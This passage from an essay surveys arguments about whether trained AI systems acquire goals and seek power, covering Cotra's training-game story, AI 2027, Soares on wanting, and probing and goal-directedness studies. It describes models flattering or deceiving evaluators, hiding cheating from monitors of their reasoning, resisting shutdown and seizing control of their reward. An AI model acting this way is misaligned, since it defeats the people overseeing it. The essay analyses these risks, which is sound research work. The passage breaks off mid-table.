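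Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the inside of such a network, which played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. They guessed that if the network planned, it would represent, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

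To test this, they trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's activations, on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted the network's future moves and pushes far better than probes given only the board, so the network's own computations must have supplied much of the information. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that would not work with a longer one. When the network had to stand still for the first five steps, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

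A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They built 200 levels for moving the player and 200 for pushing a box, each with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then added patterns taken from the probes, meant to represent a plan that avoided the short route and started on the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with patterns from random, untrained probes.

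| Layer of the network changed | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied a lot between sets, but the gap was large in most comparisons. This is good evidence that the network contains plans and acts on them, even though nobody built a planner into it. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment, since this network's design suits the grid of a Sokoban level unusually well.

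The experiment provides less evidence about goals. The probes read out future moves and pushes, which are parts of a plan. After the researchers changed the plan, the network still got the boxes onto the targets, as one would expect if it has a goal separate from any particular plan. But habits for finishing a level, whatever the route so far, could have the same effect. A more direct test would be to find and change what makes the network prefer one plan to another, then see whether it planned competently for a different result, such as lining the boxes up along a wall.

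Language models are harder to interpret. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that these models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. But a model can represent a goal without having it, just as a novelist can represent a murderer's goals without sharing them. Ngo and colleagues also cite researchers who analyzed the internals of small networks of the type that language models use, and found an internally represented objective and a simple procedure for optimizing it. Those networks were solving prediction problems within their input, so the finding fits the definition by Hubinger and colleagues better than it fits the idea of a goal about outcomes in the world.

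Ngo and colleagues say their argument doesn't require existing networks to have such goals, only that the goals will become much more common. They expect this because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with long tasks, so developers will build networks that can plan and training will push those networks to do it. The Sokoban result supports the part about planning, but it doesn't show how far into the future the goals of more capable systems will reach.

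### Whether goals are inner parts at all

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea that a system's behaviour comes from a goal inside it. They mainly argue against the claim that training will probably produce schemers, systems that behave well only to gain power later, because so many goals would lead a system to scheme. They think this reasoning fails even if goals are real, because the number of forms something could take doesn't show that training will probably produce it. They also argue against what they call goal realism, the view that goals are more basic than behaviour and explain it. They favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits triggered by different situations, and that people talk about goals as a convenient way to summarize those habits.

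One argument is that a separate "goal slot", whose contents one could swap without changing the rest of the system, would be inefficient. The system would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case that goal changed. Networks usually do better when developers train the whole network for its task, so training is unlikely to produce a slot.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective may have little to do with what a system does. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough proposals, they expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to find ruthless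 ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's administrator, because the classifier learned from past plans what safe ones look like, and blackmail doesn't look especially safe.

Their last example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether the frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since both aims would have fed its ancestors equally well. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved the right way in the situations they were likely to meet, and the same is true of training.

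The argument about goal slots does little to weaken the definition given by Ngo and colleagues, which was meant to cover networks without one. The hospital system doesn't clearly have an internally represented goal, because its classifier scores a plan by its resemblance to past plans, without predicting what would happen if the staff carried it out. PlaNet predicts what will happen and then scores the result, but a plan with a high score can still fail. Hafner and colleagues warn that with one simpler kind of transition model, the planner can easily exploit the model's mistakes. A planner that does this will often fail at its task, so searching harder for high scores may not always make a system better at reaching its goal in the real world.

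The Sokoban network also counts against the strongest reading of goal reductionism, because it represents its plans internally, and changing them changes how it plays for the rest of a game. A reductionist can accept this and still deny that the plans come from a goal.

Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation. By that standard, the agent in the boxes experiment did learn something different from what its designers wanted, because it behaved differently once there were more keys than boxes. But one can describe that difference without mentioning an inner goal. The question that matters, and is easier to test, is how often such differences will appear in situations that developers didn't train for, and how serious they will be.

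The evidence on that is mixed. A commenter under their essay describes another experiment, in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, which suggests that a small amount of variety in training can prevent this kind of error. Variety helps only when developers know what to vary, though, and another commenter objects that a system capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so its training record couldn't rule out a bad goal.

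If Belrose and Pope are right, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect that a system will pursue the same outcome in new circumstances by whatever means work there. A planner with an inner goal of acquiring resources would find ways of doing so that never came up in training, but a system with a set of habits that people summarize as "acquiring resources" might seek only the kinds of resources, and use only the methods, that training rewarded. Deceptive alignment also becomes harder to explain, because it requires a goal that stays the same while the system behaves as though it had a different one.

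Some of the danger would remain. Belrose and Pope themselves leave open which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations, and what will happen when people run language models as agents for a long time. Ngo and colleagues note that a policy can learn to exploit flaws in its rewards where supervisors are unlikely to notice, even if it doesn't plan or have broad goals. It only has to detect that different behaviour is rewarded in different parts of its training. Such a system could be hard to supervise and do a lot of harm, but we would need a further argument to show that it would try to take control of the world.

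## Dangerous agents as the default product of training

Even with a definition of goals, we still need to determine which goals, if any, a company's training will give a system. Bales and colleagues recommend that people making arguments about power-seeking consider this question more closely, because developers' intentions, training methods and technical limits will all restrict the goals that AI systems have. One way to do so is to describe a particular training process and work out, step by step, what it would produce. Alignment researchers call this kind of argument a training story.

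The classical argument starts from an agent with a final goal, whereas a training story has to explain how an agent results from what a company does to a neural network. The best-known training story is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), in which she concludes that, on three assumptions, AI systems are more likely than not to take over from humanity. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes) that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems.

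### Three assumptions about the developer

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific and technical research. Her assumptions are mostly about what companies like Magma will do:

- Racing forward: companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity if they were so inclined.
- HFDT scales far: a method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT, is enough to produce such models once companies apply it to larger networks and harder tasks.
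- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic and obvious measures against a takeover.

She finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to find out what would happen without special precautions, and doesn't claim they are true. So her "more likely than not" isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%, which already accounts for people noticing the danger and reacting to it. Her scenario is also simpler than the future she expects, in which AI improves more slowly, different models specialize, and companies keep training their models while using them. She doesn't think these complications would change the conclusion.

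### How Alex learns to play the training game

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. After that, Magma uses reinforcement learning. It divides Alex's work into episodes, each a series of observations, actions and occasional rewards, and adjusts the network to increase this sum:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

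Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

The tasks range from mathematical puzzles and games to writing software and giving business advice. People judge much of the work, and they try to reward good conduct as well as skill. They might reward Alex much less for winning a game by cheating than for losing honestly. When Magma's researchers find a type of situation in which Alex deceives people, they add similar situations to its training, penalize the deception and test Alex on fresh cases. Cotra expects this to work for any bad behaviour that people can understand and test for. Eventually, Alex behaves well in every safety test that Magma can set up.

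Cotra assumes that Alex can make creative plans for long-term goals in unfamiliar situations, since Magma wouldn't be satisfied with a research model that couldn't. She infers that Alex also has situational awareness, because it works with people who rate its answers, it does machine learning research itself, and its developers probably tell it outright that it is a model in training. She compares Alex to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects the chances of making partner.

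A model that understands how people will judge its work can try to be judged well instead of doing what they really want. Cotra calls this playing the training game. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. Today's evaluators presumably have mistaken beliefs too. Alex could also earn reward by flattering them, or by making Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day while making rare, expensive shortages more likely.

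Suppose the evaluators judge correctly in 99% of episodes, and that an honest model and a second model that plays the training game both earn 0.9 in those episodes. In the other 1%, the honest model earns 0.6 and the second model still earns 0.9. The honest model then averages 0.897 and the second model 0.9, so training slightly favours the second model. If Magma corrected all the evaluators' mistakes, both models would average 0.9 and the rewards would favour neither.

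In the essay's *Appendices* on Cold Takes, Cotra argues that the obvious remedies would change how Alex plays the game but wouldn't stop it from playing. Magma could have well-informed people grade how honestly Alex talks to less informed ones, as ninth-graders might grade its conversations with sixth-graders. Alex could respond by acting as if Magma's best evaluators were always watching and exploiting only the mistakes that even they make. Magma could also set traps, such as a fake opportunity to hack the website where evaluators enter their scores. Alex would then take fewer such opportunities, because it would be less sure which were real, but it would also have a reason to get better at recognizing traps.

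Cotra doesn't think that AIs would threaten humanity just by telling people what they want to hear, which students, employees and politicians also do. But she argues that training hasn't selected for straightforward honesty, so nobody should count on AIs being honest when the stakes are higher.

### What changes when human control weakens

Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex, perhaps millions, to work on research. The copies work much faster than people, and some of their research goes into making more and better copies. Magma's staff soon can no longer follow the details, and they reward the copies for crude signs of success such as rising profits.

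Until now, Alex has earned the most reward by broadly giving people what they want. Once the copies could overpower people, they could earn more by controlling the reward themselves. Cotra considers several things that "reward" might mean to Alex. If it is a number stored in a datacenter, the copies could seize the datacenter and change the number. If it is certain people entering a high score, the copies could take those people hostage. If it is people's belief that all is well, the copies could feed them false reports.

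Suppose an episode's reward runs from 0 to 1, and Alex averages 0.8 by pleasing people. A successful takeover would bring 1 every time and a failed one 0. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected reward than pleasing people only if the chance of success is above 80%. If the copies could instead record a reward of 10, a chance above 8% would be enough.

But Magma trains Alex to increase only the sum of its rewards within an episode. If an episode lasts a day and a takeover would take a month, a model that wanted only that sum would have no reason to start one. Cotra writes that a takeover would let Alex keep its rewards high indefinitely, but this would give Alex a reason to take over only if it had come to care about reward beyond the current episode. She admits that "maximize reward" is ambiguous, but her readings of it differ mainly in what counts as reward, not in how long Alex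 cares about it.

She also thinks it quite plausible that Alex won't want reward at all. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Training might similarly leave Alex with a mixture of strange desires. She argues that Alex could probably satisfy these desires better, whatever they are, if humans didn't control it and keep trying to change it. If Alex tried to escape human control too early, Magma would penalize the attempt, and Alex would probably learn to be more patient.

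### Whether the motive matters

Cotra assumes much more about the company than about what Alex wants. The table separates her premises from the steps she derives from them.

| Step | Premise or inference | What it requires of Alex's motives |
|---|---|---|
| Magma trains the most powerful model it can, with basic safety measures | Premise | Nothing |
| Alex can plan creatively for long-term goals | Premise | It can pursue such goals, whichever they are |
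| Alex understands its own situation | Inferred from its tasks and data | Nothing |
| Alex plays the training game | Inferred from evaluators' mistakes | It wants reward, or something that getting reward helps with |
| Alex tries to take over | Inferred from the change in its opportunities | It wants something that human control limits, for long enough to make a takeover worthwhile |

The last step doesn't require reward-seeking in particular, but it does require a motive that makes people an obstacle. A model that simply wants to carry out its user's current instruction, including an instruction to stop, has no stake in the old instruction when the user changes their mind, so the change doesn't get in its way. But people would be an obstacle to a model that wanted as many instructions as possible carried out over the next century, since they give too few and some of those are hard to follow.

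An honest model is a less clear case. It couldn't use false reports to take over, and people could discover its plans by asking about them. But if it were strong enough, it could take over openly, so honesty protects people only while they can still act on what they learn.

Cotra discusses two similar cases, a model that sincerely wants to help people and a model with moral rules against seizing power. She argues that the first would have had to manipulate its evaluators to keep earning high rewards, so by the end of training it would behave exactly like models with quite different goals. Helping people would be just one of many goals that Alex might have. As for the second, most humans have such rules, but she argues that they wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel if a group with different values had near-absolute control over them. That reply works for a model with interests of its own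 that human control frustrates, but the model that only follows instructions has no such interests.

Her argument therefore covers a wide range of motives, as long as they concern lasting outcomes. To rule out motives that don't, she has to show that training would remove them, and the evidence for that is weaker. Evaluators may often reward flattery by mistake, but they will seldom reward theft, threats or attempts to disable oversight. A model could learn both to flatter people and to have a strong aversion to overpowering them. The 0.003 advantage in the example above might also be too small to matter in limited training.

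David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that deceptive alignment depends largely on the order in which a model's abilities develop. It requires a model to understand both what its developers want and that it is in training. If the model understands their wishes well before it understands its own situation, training can make it care about those wishes in the meantime. Wheaton also thinks pretraining is unlikely to produce long-term goals, since it doesn't reward predicting the current word worse in order to predict a later one better. Cotra grants that a drive to help people would increase reward early in training, but so would many other drives, such as one to finish tasks quickly.

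### From Cotra's scenario to *AI 2027*

Developers now train language-model agents with reinforcement learning on long tasks such as writing code and searching the web, which resembles the later part of Alex's training. Programs or other AI models do much more of the scoring than Cotra imagined. An agent can't flatter a program that tests code, but it may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Cotra wrote in 2022 that many researchers already thought fully automated rewards carried a high risk of misalignment and were more hopeful about human feedback, so the change hardly weakens her case. The agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 had developed a "universal cheat", according to the investigation that Cotra and her colleagues published.

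The most detailed recent training story is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its research with a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. A written document, the Spec, describes how the models should behave, but OpenBrain's researchers can't check whether a model has adopted the Spec or only seems to follow it so far.

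Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how such a model might acquire its goals:

1. Pretraining gives the network a model of the world and the ability to play the part of any author or character.
2. Training to follow instructions fixes one part, probably more or less the intended one of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model now knows what it is.
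3. Reinforcement learning on long tasks distorts that part. "Honest" might come to allow a convenient turn of phrase, or helpfulness might start to outweigh honesty.
4. The model's goals change less and less, and it learns to play the training game.
5. Once huge numbers of copies are doing the company's research, they may scheme against their developers to achieve the goals they actually have.

The third step explains how a means could become an end. At first, the model might gather resources or impress people because it reasons that this will help it complete its task. Repeating this reasoning every time uses computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit. Eventually the model pursues resources for their own sake. Ngo and colleagues had listed a less specific version of this idea among their routes to misaligned goals. This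 step also suggests that a model could start with roughly the right motives, as Wheaton hopes, and lose them later.

In the scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of the Spec and tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, but it isn't plotting against the company. Agent-4 has been distorted further and has goals of its own. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely different kinds of goals were to feature prominently in a system like Agent-3. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because a system can have several goals.

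| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or scoring well | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward, or are useful for many goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Reward-seeking is the motive Cotra discusses most, and the three disagree about it by a factor of ten. The argument for expecting it is that a model pursuing any other goal will sometimes get less reward, so training should keep pushing the model towards wanting reward itself. But Kokotajlo notes that such conflicts may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and that human brains also learn from rewards, yet few people care mainly about them. A reward-seeker should also be fairly easy to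 catch, because developers can offer it a real reward for plainly breaking the rules and see whether it accepts.

The story does not assume an expected utility maximizer, a model that Kokotajlo thinks misleads people in practice. He expects advanced systems to have principles, such as keeping promises, as well as goals. They may also pursue different goals in different circumstances, like a company that seeks profit but would turn to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. Their goals may be stable only in situations like those in training.

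The story does assume that OpenBrain's models can work on their own for weeks, that they know they are models in training, and that the goals they end up with still guide them when they have a chance to act against the company. The last assumption fits badly with the idea that goals may be stable only in familiar situations, because a real opportunity to take over would be very unfamiliar. Kokotajlo says that a system might act unpredictably in that situation, though still very competently. Such behavior would be alarming, but it gives less reason to predict a takeover in particular.

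Later updates corrected parts of *AI 2027*. In July 2025, the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was moved a year and a half later. A November update added that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with medians somewhat later. These corrections concern how fast AI will improve, so they are not evidence for or against the scenario's account of how models acquire goals.

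### Agents whose goals people can read

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents like Auto-GPT, which people were building in 2023, make existential catastrophe less likely. In these agents, ordinary software surrounds a language model and stores the agent's goals, plans and memories as sentences. Somebody who wants coffee and a working off switch can write that down instead of turning it into a reward. The language model can already interpret the words, so the goal is less likely to generalize in a strange way. If the agent decides to disable the switch, people can read the plan in plain English.

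This is a serious objection to Cotra, because her argument relies on rewards that fail to capture what people want. The objection applies best when the written goal directs the agent. But the language model inside the agent has also been trained, and developers now train it further on the kind of long task the agent will carry out. If the third step in Kokotajlo's account is right, that training can give the model motives that don't appear in the text, or change how it interprets words like "honest".

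Kokotajlo compares such a system to a company with a lofty mission statement. The company rejects any option that obviously conflicts with its mission, then picks the most profitable of the rest. The mission affects its choices, but someone who had read only the mission statement would often predict them wrongly. Similarly, an agent might obey "leave your off switch alone" and still find other ways to keep people from interrupting it.

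The agent's written reasoning could reveal such motives if it reflects how the agent really decides. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time. The models didn't need written reasoning to use a hint, but a complicated plan may be hard to carry out without it. In another 2025 study, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning was very useful for catching it cheating on programming tasks. But when they trained the model not to express any intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

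Readable reasoning helps most if developers don't train it to look good and models keep reasoning in ordinary language. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain gives up the second condition in March 2027, when its models begin passing themselves long lists of numbers that people can't read. When the scenario was published in April 2025, its authors knew of no leading company that had done this with its most advanced models. *AI 2027* also says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

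### How much depends on every step

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, because readers who find each step plausible may not multiply the probabilities the way Carlsmith did. If five steps are each 85% likely, given the ones before, the whole story is only 44% likely.

The usual defence is that many of the details could change without changing the outcome. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors gave the AI's goal in their scenario a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He said any specific prediction of an AI's goal is bound to be unlikely, because the exact goal is so hard to predict. But a takeover doesn't require that exact goal if many others would also lead to one.

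The strength of this defence depends on which details one replaces. Suppose a system has a 25% chance of wanting lasting reward, a 45% chance of having some other lasting goal, and a 30% chance of mainly following instructions and rules. Suppose also that it has a 60% chance of attempting a takeover in either of the first two cases and a 5% chance in the third. The overall chance of an attempted takeover is then about 44%. If reward-seeking turns out to be impossible and its 25% is divided proportionally between the other two cases, the overall chance falls only to 38%. If instead the system has an 80% chance of mainly following instructions and rules, the overall chance falls to 16%.

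The risk therefore depends little on which lasting goal a system will have, but heavily on whether it will have one at all and whether people will notice and stop it. Cotra's conclusion leaves out much of the uncertainty about how people will respond, because she assumes that companies race ahead and take few precautions.

These stories are also hard to test by watching how models behave. Cotra points out that if a company trains away bad behaviour and doesn't see it again, the model may be playing the training game, though optimists can take the same record as evidence that safety training works. In the *Appendices* on Cold Takes, she describes a result that would change her mind. Researchers would take a model that can recognize red, reward it for approaching red things, and correctly predict that it will learn to approach purple things instead. Many such predictions in different areas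 would show that researchers understand when training fails to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, and so when an honest model might survive. In 2022 she thought she could learn little from most experiments, because models weren't yet creative or aware enough to play the training game. That reason is much weaker for the agents of 2026.

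## Wanting defined by behaviour alone

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares says that an AI wants an outcome, in a "behaviorist sense", if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about what happens inside the AI, so he doesn't have to explain what training puts into a network, as Cotra and Kokotajlo must, or what a goal inside one would look like, as Ngo and colleagues must.

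He illustrates this with a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, whatever mechanism produced this behaviour.

Soares was replying to people who thought language models had made the expectation that AI would have goals look wrong, since the models didn't seem to want much. He pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks such as large engineering projects, and claimed that this was more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want much.

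### The argument in premises

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system can finish such tasks reliably only if it keeps finding ways around the obstacles and returning to the same target.
3. A system that does this wants the target, in the behaviourist sense.
4. Therefore, a system that reliably finishes long tasks wants something.
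5. What it wants need not be what its developers trained it to do or what its users asked for.
6. A person who tries to shut it down is one more obstacle.
7. Therefore, it will tend to find a way around that person too.

The third step is true by definition, and Soares says the link between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological to him. The second step is plausible because a system can't plan for everything in advance. If a biological experiment can come out in ten ways, and each result calls for a different next experiment, a complete plan for six experiments must cover a million possible sequences of results. Choosing each experiment after seeing the last result is much easier.

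A good chess engine, for example, can steer the board into a position where its opponent is checkmated, whatever moves the opponent makes. An observer can predict that the engine will win without knowing which moves it will make or whether it has anything like a desire to win.

Soares admits he gives even less argument for the fifth step. Like Cotra, he appeals to the mismatch between what evolution selected humans for and what they came to want, and he adds the example of birth control. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, warns against this kind of comparison because people's intuitions about intelligence come from the only examples they have known, all of which arose through biological evolution.

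Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea of wanting in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Resources for Chapter 3* on the book's website, they explain that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They add that such an AI may or may not have human-style feelings.

Defining wanting by behaviour answers one common objection to the book but not another. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on the blog Computational Complexity, says that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could certainly do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. If the objection is that computers have no feelings, the definition answers it. But a description that predicts an AI's behaviour in its ordinary work may still fail in new situations, and no definition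 can rule that out.

### Rivers, thermostats and chess engines

A river reaches the sea from many starting points and despite many obstacles. It flows around rocks, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it spills over the top. By Soares's definition, the river seems to want to reach the sea, at least a little, which he can accept because he thinks wanting comes in degrees. But a river can't anticipate anything, so it doesn't meet the definition on the book's website. If it flows into a basin with no outlet, it stays there, even if only a short climb separates it from a valley that leads to the sea.

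A thermostat keeps a room warm on cold nights and when somebody leaves a window open, but it can't correct for a change in its own wiring. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature dropped, the thermostat would turn on the air conditioner and make the room colder still.

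A chess engine copes with a far greater variety of obstacles, but all of them are legal moves. *Chess bots do not have goals* accepts that such a program pursues winning within the rules, but points out that it doesn't react when its opponent cheats, try to distract a human player or look for more games to win. Many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win in the wider world. Training doesn't favour those few, and processing anything except the board would even waste computation.

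The critic was responding to *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. A staff member who had worked on it replied that the chess example was only meant to show that AI can beat humans at a cognitive task and pursue one goal over many turns. As far as this person knew, nobody there thinks that enough training would make a chess program dangerous. In their view, chess programs are safe because they can do so few things, not because they lack goals. Developers can list every move such a program could make and check that none is harmful, but they can't do this for a system that can write any text or run any program.

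The two sides agree about chess programs but disagree about what they imply for general systems. The critic thinks a language model could learn to play chess very well without acquiring any preference for winning outside the game. The institute argues that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as a chess engine is on the board. The example of chess engines can't settle this, because a chess engine can only play chess.

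### From the assigned task to everything else

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program. The agent could abandon the task, but instead it works around missing files, misleading documentation and a server that keeps crashing. By Soares's definition, it wants the program repaired, even though it stops as soon as somebody tells it to.

Whether a system wants something in this sense therefore depends on which obstacles we consider. The fourth step of the argument establishes that a capable system overcomes the obstacles that come up in its tasks. The sixth and seventh steps hold only if it also overcomes people who try to stop it.

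Soares expects this because he thinks hard enough tasks will produce a general skill. He describes the result as "a generalized obstacle-surmounting engine", which notices whatever is interfering with its plans and deals with it. Many obstacles in ordinary work are people, such as a supplier who won't answer or a rival who has bought the last of the stock. An agent that runs a business has to learn to get around some people, and it might not learn to make an exception for its operators.

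But developers can train for that exception directly, by interrupting an agent in thousands of tasks and rewarding it for stopping. People also learn to treat some obstacles differently from others. A good lawyer will work around lost documents and surprise witnesses but won't bribe the judge, even if that is the only way to win.

A review posted beneath Soares's essay accepts that success at long tasks and want-like behaviour go together. The reviewer notes that investors complain about the very fact that reassures people worried about AI, namely that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own. As the investors get what they want, the reassurance will disappear. But the reviewer sees three ways to avoid disaster:

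- The AI could also want to act with integrity, and this could outweigh its other wants when they conflict.
- Its want could work in a way that doesn't extend to situations where it could turn on its operators.
- People could avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, for example by keeping humans involved in each decision.

The behaviourist definition leaves the first two possibilities open. The reviewer thinks all three face plenty of difficulties, but complains that Soares doesn't discuss any of them.

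Language models raise a further difficulty. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a user can make an agent out of a model by repeatedly asking it what to do next. If a person gets past every obstacle to opening a bakery this way, the person and the model together want a bakery in the behaviourist sense. But the person can change the target at any time. If they ask about a bookshop the next day, the model will help with that instead, because it has no stake in the bakery.

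A defender can fairly reply that the pair still wants something, and that whether people can see and change what an AI wants is a separate question. But the argument then has two parts, and the link between long tasks and wanting supports only the first, that the system wants something. The second part, that people won't be able to control what it wants, needs something like Cotra's account of training.

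The first half is now hard to deny. Levine reports that in 2019 AI could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled human seconds, and that by May 2026 it could do the same with tasks that take about sixteen hours. Systems that manage such tasks must want something in Soares's sense, at least to a degree. But the definition is so easy to meet that meeting it is weak evidence of danger.

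### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to make the behavioural idea precise enough to test. In *Discovering Agents*, they define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their simplest example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, since the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit does fit the definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

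In another example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right.

- Going right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

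Suppose the experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 25% of the time, which swaps the two probabilities. A mouse that discovers this and wants the cheese will start going left, but one that only has a habit of going right will keep going right. The test therefore distinguishes two mice that behaved identically before the change.

The table applies both ideas to the earlier examples.

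| System | Obstacles it overcomes | An obstacle it doesn't overcome | Adapts if its actions have new effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | Rocks, landslides | A basin with no outlet | No |
| Thermostat | Cold nights, open windows | New wiring | No |
| Chess engine | Any legal move | Somebody putting the board away | Only if somebody updates its model of the game |
| Agent that repairs a program | Missing files, crashes | An instruction to stop | Yes, if it can learn of the change |

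Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control an air conditioner, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly hold that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent by itself, because it can't adapt after training ends, but that the training process is an agent. This limit on adapting seems to apply less to language-model agents, which can read that a command now does something different and change their plans without further training.

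The test can also detect steering outside the assigned task. Some researchers had proposed making recommender systems safer by rewarding them for clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for real clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from data on how past users behaved. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the policy that training produces. The system would then be steering opinions to get clicks, even though nobody had assigned it that task.

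Suppose a coffee robot keeps standing between people and its off switch. Researchers could test why in the same way, by disconnecting the switch, letting the robot detect that it no longer works, and seeing whether the robot still stands there. If it moves away, it was probably blocking people because the switch could turn it off.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score instead, which they base on Dennett's intentional stance. They first choose a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function $U$. They then imagine agents with that goal at every level of skill, each behaving as randomly as its level of skill allows. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these imagined agents predicts the real system's behaviour than random guessing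 does. For a single decision between $n$ options, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the real system's policy, $\pi'$ is the policy of an imagined agent, and $a$ is the action taken in situation $s$. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", entropy being a measure of randomness.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imagined agent also goes towards it 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the agent's average score for predicting the mouse is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the difference is about 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the difference is about 0.69, the most possible with two options.

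The same mouse can have very different scores for different goals:

| Mouse | Candidate goal: getting the cheese | Candidate goal: being on the right |
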